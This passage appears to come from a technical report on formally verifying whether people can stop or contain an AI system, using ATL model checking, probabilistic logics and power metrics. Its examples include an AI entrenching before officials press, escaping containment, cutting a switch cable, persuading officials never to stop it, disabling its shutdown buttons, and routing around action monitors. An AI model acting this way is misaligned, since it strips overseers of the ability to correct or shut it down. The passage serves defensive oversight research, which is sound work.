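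The conditions in these strategies can mention only facts the voter can observe, so every natural strategy is also uniform. Jamroga and colleagues wrote out a strategy for each of several tasks and measured its size.

| What the voter does | Size |
|---|---|
| Votes and checks the receipt online | 15 |
| Also carries out two optional checks at the polling station | 21 |
| Votes and checks the receipt, with the serial number and the preferences as separate tasks | 17 |
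| Votes and checks the receipt symbol by symbol | 29 |

The optional checks increase the size from 15 to 21 and the number of steps from 9 to 13. But three of the four rows describe the same task at different levels of detail, and the size almost doubles from the coarsest to the finest. A safety board could use the measure to compare two drafts of a stop procedure if it described both in the same detail, but it couldn't judge whether a procedure is easy from a figure such as 15 alone.

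The time a strategy takes can matter more than the length of its list of rules. Checking the receipt symbol by symbol takes 11 + 2n + 2m steps, where n is the length of the serial number and m is the number of preferences. With ten characters and five preferences, that is 41 steps, although the list of rules is no longer than for a two-character serial number.

The measure also leaves out how hard the actions are. Someone who wants to control a vote by demanding to see it and punishing disobedience needs a strategy of size 16. Someone who infects the voting machine and replaces the vote needs one of size only 6, because "infect the machine" is a single action and actions don't add to the size. That figure presumably understates how hard it is to infect a voting machine. All these figures come from a model, and Jamroga and colleagues didn't observe any voters, so it is still unknown how well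 size predicts what people will do.

### Limited resources and vague goals

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the resources that actions use. In its logic, HumanATL[F], every action uses up part of a budget b that nobody can refill, and a coalition must reach its goal within that budget, using lists of size at most k.

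Suppose an official starts with ten units of attention, and each round of waiting uses one unit while pressing the button uses two. She can wait for eight rounds and still press. If the alarm first sounds after nine rounds, she has one unit left and can't respond. An AI that behaves well for long enough therefore makes the rule "wait until the alarm sounds, then press" fail, even though the rule has size 2 and the button still works. A supply that nobody can refill describes a drone's battery better than a person's attention, which recovers with rest, but the example shows why a claim about lasting control needs to include shifts and replacements.

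HumanATL[F] also lets facts and goals be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If the system stops completely and hospital services continue at a degree of 0.6, then "the system stops and the services continue" has degree 0.6. The value of a claim about ability is the highest degree that the coalition can guarantee in the worst case. A ministry could use these values to compare two shutdown plans that both disrupt services, even though both plans might fail if the formula could only be true or false.

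If the two bounds, k and b, are fixed, the time needed to check a formula grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. If the bounds are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for formulas with one strategic operator and a goal that is either true or false, so a program can check a proposed strategy quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. For formulas in general, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, which means that a polynomial-time program could solve it if it could get instant answers to NP problems. If rules can also depend on the history of the game, polynomial memory is enough to check a formula.

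Aruta and colleagues tried their program on a drone rescue. A carrier drone has to bring an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it across a small grid. The carrier has five units of battery. Moving up uses two and moving right uses three, so one move in each direction uses all five. The program returned two rules: move right if the pursuer is at least 0.5 away, and otherwise move up.

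Three problems weaken this example. The explanation of the first rule reverses its condition, so that the carrier moves right when the pursuer is too close. The bound k = 2 counts rules, but the list has size 3 by the logic's definition. The pruned game also fixes the pursuer's behaviour to a single rule, whereas the formula requires the carrier to succeed against every pursuer. The program's answers matched those of an existing method in nearly 1,000 trials, which is better evidence for it. By default, though, the program counts a goal as achieved only at degree 1, so the final verdict has no intermediate degrees of truth.

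### Asking a language model for a plan

Short lists of rules are easy to follow but hard to find because there are so many candidates. With five basic facts, three connectives, two actions and k = 4, the standard upper bound on their number is 8¹⁶ × 2⁴, or about 4.5 quadrillion. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, to propose a list for each coalition member from a description of the game. A model checker then tests the proposal against everything the other agents could do. If the proposal fails but some strategy might work, the language model is given an explanation and tries again.

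The dataset contains 4,211 games. Five experts selected and modelled the first scenarios, and a program then produced variants, for example by renaming agents or redirecting transitions. The method gave the right result in 92% of the 1,411 games in the evaluation. In 41 games, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In another 72, it proposed nothing valid although a strategy of some size existed. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, because the check for an existing strategy ignored the limit k. The 92% excludes 51 further games in which the model's answer was cut off at the length limit. Counting them as failures would reduce the figure to about 89%.

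The largest games, with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a bound of 100, took about 200 seconds. An earlier exhaustive-search program timed out at 14 states, with three agents and a bound of 10. A bound of 100 still keeps each agent's strategy short, because divided among 11 agents it allows about nine symbols each, roughly what the customer needs at the ticket machine.

The method suits oversight because nobody has to trust the language model. Any plan the checker accepts works in the model of the game, whoever proposed it. A safety board could even ask an AI system for a plan to shut that system down, since a faulty plan would not pass the checker. But the system could withhold a good plan, so a failed search would not prove that no plan exists.

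### Ensuring something with a given probability

Even a simple plan may rely on equipment that sometimes fails, and then no strategy guarantees success. Probabilistic versions of ATL replace the guarantee with a minimum probability. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥p φ means that coalition A has a joint strategy under which φ holds with probability at least p, whatever strategies everyone else follows. The model may include chance events, and agents may choose their moves at random.

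Suppose each button on the stop committee fails independently one time in a hundred. Officials 1 and 2 can then stop the system in the next step with probability 0.99², or about 98%. All three together can do so with probability 99.97%, because the stop succeeds unless at least two buttons fail. In plain ATL, the claim that the coalition can stop the system would be false for both coalitions if buttons can fail, and true for both if they can't. Adding a probability threshold therefore lets us express the benefit of a third official, which we can't do in plain ATL. It also lets us express Chin and colleagues' idea that control has to be reliable but not perfect.

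Failure rates are estimates. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) describes methods that assume the worst values within a range of uncertainty. If the failure rate could be anything from 1% to 3%, officials 1 and 2 can guarantee a probability of only 0.97², or about 94%. If all three buttons share a power supply that fails 1% of the time, no number of officials can raise the probability above 99%.

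In the channel-guessing game, neither side can ensure the outcome it wants in plain ATL, but the human can choose at random which channel to block. Suppose the human blocks the left channel with probability r. The AI stays contained with probability r if it goes left and 1 − r if it goes right. The human can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest when r is one half. So ⟨⟨human⟩⟩^≥½ X contained is true, and it is false for any higher threshold. By the same reasoning, the AI can ensure its escape with probability one half. If the AI can predict the human's random choice, the probability of containment that the human can guarantee falls to zero.

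More generally, an overseer who can block b out of c channels can ensure containment with probability b/c. Blocking nine of ten channels gives 90% for a single attempt, but the probability that the AI stays contained through ten daily attempts is only about 35%. The threshold in a safety case should therefore apply to the whole period of use, with G in the formula instead of X.

### When outsiders are not opponents

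The operator treats people outside the coalition the same way with or without a probability threshold. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that checking these formulas essentially reduces to solving a two-player game in which the coalition plays against everyone else acting together.

This can make people seem to have much less control than they do. Official 1 can't ensure a stop alone, because officials 2 and 3 might both wait. But suppose each of them independently presses 90% of the time when the system needs stopping. If official 1 presses, the stop succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%. The ATL formula is still false, just as it would be if the AI had bribed both colleagues to wait. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩^≥p X stopped is also false for every p above zero.

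In *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga describe alternating-time temporal logic's requirement that a strategy succeed against every possible response as an "all-or-nothing" attitude. They accept it for life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions, but find it too strict for many other purposes. Their alternative lets the modeller assume how opponents are likely to behave. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) instead give the agents different goals and look for equilibria. Stopping a dangerous AI is probably a life-critical case, so the model should still treat the AI as an opponent, though there is less reason to treat the electricity company as one.

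Robust ATL, which Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced, allows for outsiders who mostly do what people expect of them. It gives a claim of the form "always p" one of five values, depending on whether p holds

- always,
- always from some point on,
- infinitely often,
- at least once,
- never.

Suppose a specification requires that if the electricity company always supplies power, the officials always have a working switch. In an ordinary logic, a single power cut makes the "if" part false, so the specification is satisfied even if the switch never works again. Robust ATL requires that a small violation of the assumption cause at most a small violation of the goal, so if the power fails only a finite number of times, the switch must also fail only a finite number of times. Checking stays in the same complexity class. But that finite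 number has no upper limit, and an AI may need only one lapse to lock the officials out. Robust ATL therefore suits goals that people can recover after a lapse.

Someone who can't guarantee success can still use a best-effort strategy, which *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) defines as a strategy that no other strategy strictly dominates. The comparison is the same as in the test for joint ability, except that the agent considers everything outsiders might do. Official 1's best effort is again to press. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if outsiders' cooperation later makes the goal enforceable, a best-effort strategy will enforce it.

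Best-effort strategies always exist, so an official can use one to decide what to do, but they can't measure how much control she has. Pressing is her best effort whether her colleagues are reliable or will never press.

### Measuring power by how people behave

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham model what people would do if they had various goals and calculate how often they would succeed, rather than asking whether a winning strategy exists. They propose the result as an objective for AI systems, though one could also use it to assess how much power people have.

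The calculation starts with a person h, a state s and a possible goal g, which is a set of states. The person's ability to attain the goal is

- C(g, s) = 1 if s is in g,
- C(g, s) = 0 if s is a final state outside g,
- C(g, s) = γ × the expected value of C(g, s′) otherwise, where s′ is the next state.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal counts for less if it takes longer to attain. The expected value depends on how h behaves when pursuing g, how other people behave on average over their own possible goals, and what the AI does. The person's power, in bits, is

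I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has a power of log₂ 2 = 1. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can attain each outcome with probability one half. Her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

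Suppose the stop committee has a single round and two possible goals, "stopped" and "not stopped", ignoring the discount. Each colleague is equally likely to want either goal, and so presses half the time. If official 1 wants a stop, she presses, and the system stops unless both colleagues wait, which gives a probability of ¾. If she wants the system not to stop, she waits, and it continues unless both colleagues press, which also gives ¾. Her power is log₂(2 × 9/16), or about 0.17. In ATL, she cannot ensure either outcome on her own.

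| Person | Attains "stopped" | Attains "not stopped" | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any official on the stop committee | ¾ | ¾ | 0.17 |
| An official who decides alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A colleague of that official, with no say | ½ | ½ | −1 |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines these figures using P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the stop committee scores −1.42 and the committee with a sole decider scores −2.17. The metric therefore ranks shared power higher, whereas ATL formulas do not by themselves rank either above the other.

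The metric also allows for people's mistakes. If the chance of choosing the intended option falls as a menu grows, extra options eventually reduce power. In a standard model of such errors, with a rationality parameter of 2 and ζ = 2, power peaks at about 1.1 with about six options and falls to about 0.65 with twenty. In ATL, by contrast, giving an agent more moves never makes her less able, as long as the effects of the old moves stay the same.

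In a small simulation from the 2025 paper, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. An AI trained to increase her power fetched a key, opened the door and moved out of her way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go.

### What each approach leaves out

The power metric can't distinguish a group that could control an outcome together from one that couldn't, because its total depends only on individual power. In the earlier example, two officials must start the same stop procedure without communicating. If each expects the other to choose left half the time, each attains either result with probability one half and has a power of −1. If both controls were disconnected and a coin toss decided whether the system stopped, each official would still have a power of −1, so the total would be the same. But ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X stopped is true when the controls are connected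 and false when the coin decides.

The metric is defensible here, since officials who can't coordinate do no better than a coin flip. But a standing order to start left would give the first pair complete control and the second pair none, and the metric would show this difference only after someone had issued the order. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions in a footnote that one could instead measure every group's power over collective goals, but it doesn't develop the idea.

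The metric also takes the AI's behaviour as given. Suppose a system has no off switch, but its policy is to stop whenever its user asks. The metric then gives the user full power over whether it stops, whereas the ATL formula ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F stopped is false because the AI could refuse. The 2025 version models people as planning for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out by a commitment, but it calculates their success from the AI's actual policy.

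An AI that pursues the metric might even remove an ability that the ATL formula describes. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. It will usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press it too often or to lose too much power during a pause. In one calculation, a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI keeps the pause button only if her chance of pressing it in each step is less than about one in eleven. Disabling the button protects her power as measured by the metric, but it removes her ability to stop the system, which the ATL formula describes.

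A coalition formula has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how people are likely to behave. Suppose the AI convinces official 1 that her button is broken, so she never presses it. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped is still true, because the strategy in which she presses still exists. The power metric does change. If she wants a stop, both colleagues must now press, so her chance of getting one falls from ¾ to ¼ and her power falls from 0.17 to about −0.68.

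But suppose the AI persuades her that nobody should ever stop it. She would still know how to stop it if she wanted to, so her ability to attain that goal doesn't change. Her power stays at 0.17 because the metric counts all possible goals equally, however unlikely she is to have them. The ATL formula also stays true. An AI could persuade every official this way, so that none of them would ever press, without changing either measure. Ruling this out requires a separate condition on how the AI may influence people's goals, such as the one in Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability.

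## Checking the claim against a world model

A person can check the formulas about the stop committee by hand, because the model has three states and 18 combinations of moves. A realistic model of a ministry, its equipment and an AI system needs a model checker. These programs can only handle models up to a certain size, which limits the claims about control that anyone can check. Even when a model checker finds that a formula is true in the model, the result supports a claim about the real ministry only if the model's mistakes are harmless.

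### The cost when everyone sees everything

Alur and colleagues prove that a program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. A transition is a state together with one combination of everyone's moves. The proof makes the game turn-based by adding an intermediate state after each state for each combination of moves the coalition can choose there. For officials 1 and 2, this adds four intermediate states after run and one each after stopped and lockout. The program then works backwards from the goal through the enlarged game.

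This takes little computation for a given m, but m grows quickly with the number of agents. Each new official doubles the number of combinations in the run state, from 16 with three officials to 65,536 with fifteen. In the example of forty governments that must all cut the power in the same round, a single state has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A modeller can avoid listing them because all that matters is whether all forty governments cut the power.

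The time to check an ATL* formula can grow doubly exponentially with its length. For example, 2 to the power 2⁴ is 65,536, while 2 to the power 2⁵ is over four billion. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, so checking a short ATL* formula may still be feasible. Strategy logic is harder to check because, when strategies can depend on the whole history, no fixed number of stacked exponentials is enough for all its formulas. However, the single-goal fragment that Mogavero and colleagues identified is no harder to check than ATL*.

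### The cost when members see only part of the state

If the coalition's members see only part of the state and remember nothing, the program can no longer work backwards one state at a time. An official must do the same thing in all the states she can't tell apart, and the best move in one may be wrong in another. The program may end up trying whole strategies instead. An official who watches 20 lights and can press or wait has 2 to the power 1,048,576 strategies without memory, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

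A single agent with perfect memory is harder to check, but a program can always do it. Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg (2021), in *Knowledge-Based Strategies for Multi-Agent Teams Playing Against Nature*, build on a standard method that replaces the agent's history with the set of states she still considers possible. In the keypad example, official 2 starts with the set {run-A, run-B} and narrows it to one state by reading the code in a sealed file. A finite model has only finitely many such sets, and the agent always knows her current set, so the program can solve a larger game with full information. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets, so the time can be exponential.

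With two members, the sets aren't enough, because official 1's best move may depend on what official 2 considers possible, on what official 2 thinks official 1 considers possible, and so on. Gurov and colleagues represent this by nesting sets inside sets. A program can search all strategies up to a fixed depth of nesting, but in some games each extra level may give the team new abilities.

Alur and colleagues had already reported that the problem is undecidable for teams, citing a personal communication. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first published formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They start from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 play against agent 3. The game can follow many histories, depending on what agent 3 does,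 and each history of a certain kind stands for one cell of the machine's memory.

Agent 1 can't tell the history for one cell from an in-between history, and agent 2 can't tell the in-between history from the one for the next cell. Each agent must act the same way in histories it can't tell apart. So when agent 1 makes the move that represents a step of the machine at one cell, it must also make that move in the in-between history, and agent 2 must then pass it on to the next cell. Any mistake leads to an error state. The two agents can avoid the error forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no program can decide for every machine whether it halts.

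The formula in this proof is ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, which has the same form as "officials 1 and 2 can avoid a lockout forever". The game has finitely many states, but histories constrain one another when an agent can't tell them apart, and the chain of histories linked this way grows without limit. Such a chain needs at least two agents.

Undecidability means that no program gives the correct answer for every model, though a program may still do so for a particular one. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem becomes decidable for games with hierarchical observation, where each member sees everything that the next one sees. A chain of command in which superiors have access to their subordinates' screens would qualify, but two officials who each watch a different part of the system would not. A modeller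 can also limit the officials' memory, for example to a logbook of a hundred entries that is part of the state.

### Compact descriptions

These complexity results assume a model that lists every state. In practice, people describe a system with variables and rules, and n yes/no variables can produce 2ⁿ states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures complexity relative to the size of this shorter description. The partial-information results in the table are for strategies without memory.

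| Logic | Every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full information | P | EXP |
| ATL, partial information | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL*, partial information | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge, partial information | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

For a problem in P, doubling the model multiplies the time by at most a roughly constant factor. Problems in Δ₂ᴾ, a class that also appeared in the discussion of natural strategies, could be solved in polynomial time if a program could get instant answers to NP problems. Problems in PSPACE need an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially, though the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time. For a problem in EXP, each added variable may multiply the time.

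NEXP covers problems for which a program can check a proposed answer in exponential time, though the answer may itself be exponentially long. A strategy can be this long, since a table for 20 variables can have a million rows. P^NEXP covers problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if it had instant answers to a series of NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) covers problems that a program can solve in exponential time by alternating between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", as the formulas of strategy logic do. In the worst case, known methods for both P^NEXP and AEXP(poly) take time doubly exponential in the size of the description.

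Huang, Chen and Su had earlier classified the problem of checking ATL and ATL* formulas with partial information as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a formula about a single step, but such formulas can be checked in PSPACE. The proof that the problem is in NEXP used a procedure that alternates between the two kinds of guess, which NEXP doesn't allow. The corrected class, P^NEXP, allows for nested formulas, where the answer to one claim about ability affects the next. Checking the largest models is unlikely to be practical in either class, so the correction matters more to theorists than to someone choosing a tool.

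Another of their results matters more for oversight. For claims about a single step, deciding objective ability (from the actual state) is in PSPACE, but deciding subjective ability (from every state the members consider possible) is P^NEXP-complete. Officials need subjective ability when nobody will tell them the right move, and as far as anyone knows, it is harder to check.

### What the programs can handle

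MCMAS, a widely used model checker for multi-agent systems, stores large sets of states as compact diagrams. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) says that it then searches exhaustively through uniform strategies. A separate version, MCMAS-SLK, handles strategy logic with knowledge. VITAMIN is a newer, modular tool that lets users combine different logics with different kinds of model. PRISM-games checks claims about probabilities. STV, a research tool for partial information, uses strategy search and approximation.

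Kurpiewski and colleagues ran STV on their ring of personal AI assistants, using a computer with 96 processors and almost a terabyte of memory. The results below are for the attack in which the intruder lies about the quality of its model.

| Agents | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Time to check one formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
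| 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 28 seconds | 151 seconds |
| 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 21 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 2.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 6 | – | – | over the 8-hour limit | – |

A model with over 600 million transitions is large for a problem this hard, but it covers only five simple agents. The amount of data takes only a few values, and training raises or lowers a quality score by one. When an assistant accepts a neighbour's model, it keeps the higher of the two scores. The results therefore concern how a bad model can spread through the ring, not how real training would turn out.

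Kurpiewski and colleagues checked two claims about what the intruder can ensure once the assistants have shared their models. The claim that the intruder can keep every honest assistant at or below quality k was false in every model they could check. The claim that it can keep at least one of them there was true. So the intruder can hold back some assistant but can't be sure of holding back all of them. In their discussion, they attach these conclusions to the wrong formulas. They also conclude that the design guarantees at least one good assistant, but this doesn't follow from the intruder's inability to ensure the opposite. In the channel-guessing game, for example, the AI can't ensure its escape, but the human can't ensure containment either. To establish the guarantee, they would have had to check a formula stating that the honest assistants can ensure this outcome, or that it occurs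 whatever anyone does.

They also considered only strategies without memory. A proof that a coalition can do something still holds if its members have memory, because they can use the same strategy. But a proof that an attacker can't do something may not hold if the attacker has memory, because remembering earlier events might let it succeed. An assessor who wants to show that an AI system can't force a breach should therefore model the AI as remembering everything. The problem stays decidable if the AI is a single agent.

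Methods for checking the AI agents that companies now sell are less developed. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. The first obstacle is writing the specification. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a committee that had an AI system translate its charter into a game model would still need people to check the translation.

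The most mature method is to monitor an agent as it runs and block unsafe actions. In one study of household agents, this reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of these findings as very weak. Still, the ATL operator allows any agent outside the coalition to go around a blocked action, and a monitor that judges actions one at a time gives the coalition no strategy against this.

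### Approximate answers

Exact answers are often infeasible to compute, so STV can test a hard claim by checking two easier ones. If a coalition would fail even with full information, it also fails with partial information, so the claim is false. If the coalition meets a stricter condition that the program can compute step by step from the goal, the claim is true. Otherwise the program gives no answer. For the AI assistants, it gave a definite answer in every model it finished checking.

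The modeller can also shrink the model by merging states. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) describes how this loses information, since a fact may hold in only some of the merged states, and a transition may exist from only some of them. Its method therefore adds truth values besides true and false and gives transitions different strengths. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) applies a version with three truth values to strategy logic. An answer of "unknown" means the merged model is too coarse, so the modeller can split some states and try again.

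Jamroga and Kurpiewski suggest looking for a reasonably good strategy when an ideal one is too hard to find or doesn't exist. Their program starts with a strategy that wins if the agent sees everything, then looks for conflicts, where the strategy prescribes different moves in states the agent can't tell apart. It removes conflicts as long as this doesn't add to the states the strategy may lead to. In experiments where agents confused only a few states with one another, it found ideal strategies in cases where other methods consistently failed.

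For the keypad, the starting strategy is "enter A in run-A and B in run-B". However its conflict is removed, official 2 is left with a plan that fails in at least one of the two states. Such a plan may be the best advice available to her in an emergency, but it doesn't make the ability claim true. A safety case should cite a strategy from such a search only after a checker has confirmed that it is uniform and works from every state the official considers possible.

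### When extra moves make a proof unsafe

Dalrymple and colleagues advise that a world model should, where feasible, conservatively overapproximate the effects of the AI system and its environment, which means including everything that could happen and perhaps more. This is sound advice for requirements that must hold whatever happens, because extra possibilities only make them harder to meet. But an ability claim means that the coalition has some strategy that works, and extra moves for the coalition make such a strategy easier to find. A modeller who gives the officials every move they might have could therefore prove in the model that they can stop a system that they can't stop in reality.

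To prove an ability soundly, the model must not give the coalition moves it lacks in reality, and it must not omit moves that its opponents have. *Alternating Refinement Relations*, whose subject is *Alternating Refinement Relations* between game models, makes this precise with a condition called alternating simulation. It links states of the model to states of a more realistic system. Linked states must agree on the basic facts, and the following must hold for their next moves:

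for every coalition move a in the model, there is a coalition move a′ in reality, such that for every reply b′ by the others in reality, there is a reply b in the model, such that the two next states are again linked.

If this holds, the coalition can use a strategy for the model to choose its real moves. When the strategy calls for a move a, the coalition makes a real move a′ that has the same effect, even if the two moves have different names. When the others reply with b′, the coalition finds the reply b in the model that has the same effect and continues the strategy from there. The strategy works against every reply in the model, so it works against this one. If the coalition sees only part of the state, its members must also be able to make these translations from what they see.

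A program can test for alternating simulation in polynomial time if both systems are available as lists of states. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012) does so by turning the test into a game where one player looks for a move that the other can't match. Nobody has a list of the world's states, but a program can compare a coarse model with a detailed one, such as one based on the switch's wiring diagram. Someone then has to inspect the switch and hold drills to find out whether the detailed model matches it.

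### Two mistakes in the stop committee

Suppose official 3 can press in the model but is actually unreachable, so she can only wait. In the model, officials 1 and 3 can stop the system by both pressing, but in reality only official 1 can press. If official 2 waits and the AI entrenches, the result is a lockout, whereas in the model two presses never lead to a lockout. The simulation test therefore fails for this pair, and the claim that they can stop the system is false.

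The claim about officials 1 and 2 holds despite the same mistake, because official 3 is an outsider to them and the proof already covers the case where she waits. The full committee can also still stop the system, because officials 1 and 2 can press whenever the script calls for officials 1 and 3 to press. But not every pair of officials can stop it, so the committee can no longer tolerate a defector.

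Now suppose that all three officials are available, but the AI can cut the cable to the buttons, a move that the model leaves out. If it does so while the officials press, the presses have no effect and a lockout follows. No group of officials can then be sure of stopping the system, although in the model any two can. If the cut took effect only in the next round, two presses would stop the system first. Leaving out the move would then be harmless, because it would have the same effect as entrenching, which is already in the model.

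A modeller who is unsure of the facts can build two models. In the cautious model, the coalition has only the moves it certainly has, and outsiders have every move they might have. If the claim that the coalition has the ability is true in this model, it is true in reality. In the generous model, the coalition has every move it might have, and outsiders have only the moves they certainly have. If the claim is false in this model, it is false in reality. For example, if nobody is sure whether official 3 is reachable or whether the AI can cut the cable, the cautious model treats official 3 as unreachable and the AI as able to cut the cable, and the generous model assumes the opposite on both points.

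| Model | Officials 1 and 2 can stop the system | Officials 1 and 3 can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | true | true |
| Cautious | false | false |
| Cautious, after an inspection shows that the AI can't cut the cable | true | false |

The first two rows conflict, so they settle neither claim. The inspection settles the claim about officials 1 and 2, and a phone call to official 3 might settle the other. Comparing the two models therefore also shows which facts are worth checking first.

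Nested formulas need more care because the same person can be in the coalition in one part of the formula and outside it in another. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped means that the officials, H, never lose the ability to stop the system, whatever anyone does. In the outer part, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, the officials are outside the coalition, so the model must include everything they might do on the way to a future state, such as unplugging the switch by mistake. In the inner part, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped, they are the coalition and have to stop the system from that state, so the model may include only what they can certainly do. The modeller therefore needs two lists of moves for each official, and a checker that uses the right list in each part of the formula.

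### What the model has to contain

The model should attach each choice to a named agent and include anyone who could interfere, even someone nobody thinks of as part of the oversight system, such as the technician who maintains the cable. It should also list the moves available to each agent, with evidence that coalition members can make theirs and some reason to believe that the AI's list is complete.

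The length of a round in the model should depend on how fast the AI system can act. In the stop committee, two officials press "at the same time", but a real switch might accept presses up to two seconds apart. The AI could notice the first press and entrench itself before the second. A model that treats those two seconds as one round leaves out this possibility. With shorter rounds, the AI gets a turn between the presses, and the claim that two officials can stop it becomes false.

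The model must also specify what each official can observe. Alur and colleagues exclude formulas that require an agent to reach a goal the agent can't observe, because they think such a requirement makes no sense. An example would be requiring an official to stop the system when the official's screen never shows whether it has stopped. Gurov and colleagues list further assumptions that affect what a team can do, including whether its members see one another's actions, can communicate, and know one another's strategies. If a plan depends on a phone call, the model must include the call as a move, like the message about the stop code, along with any agent who could block it.

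No model will get all of this right. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a strategy that provably works for n steps in the model works in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per day, a one-year guarantee holds with probability at least 69%. Any value of ε is hard to justify when the AI system might look for the model's mistakes. A cable that fails by chance once in ten years has a small ε, but if the AI can cut the cable, it will fail on the day the officials need it.
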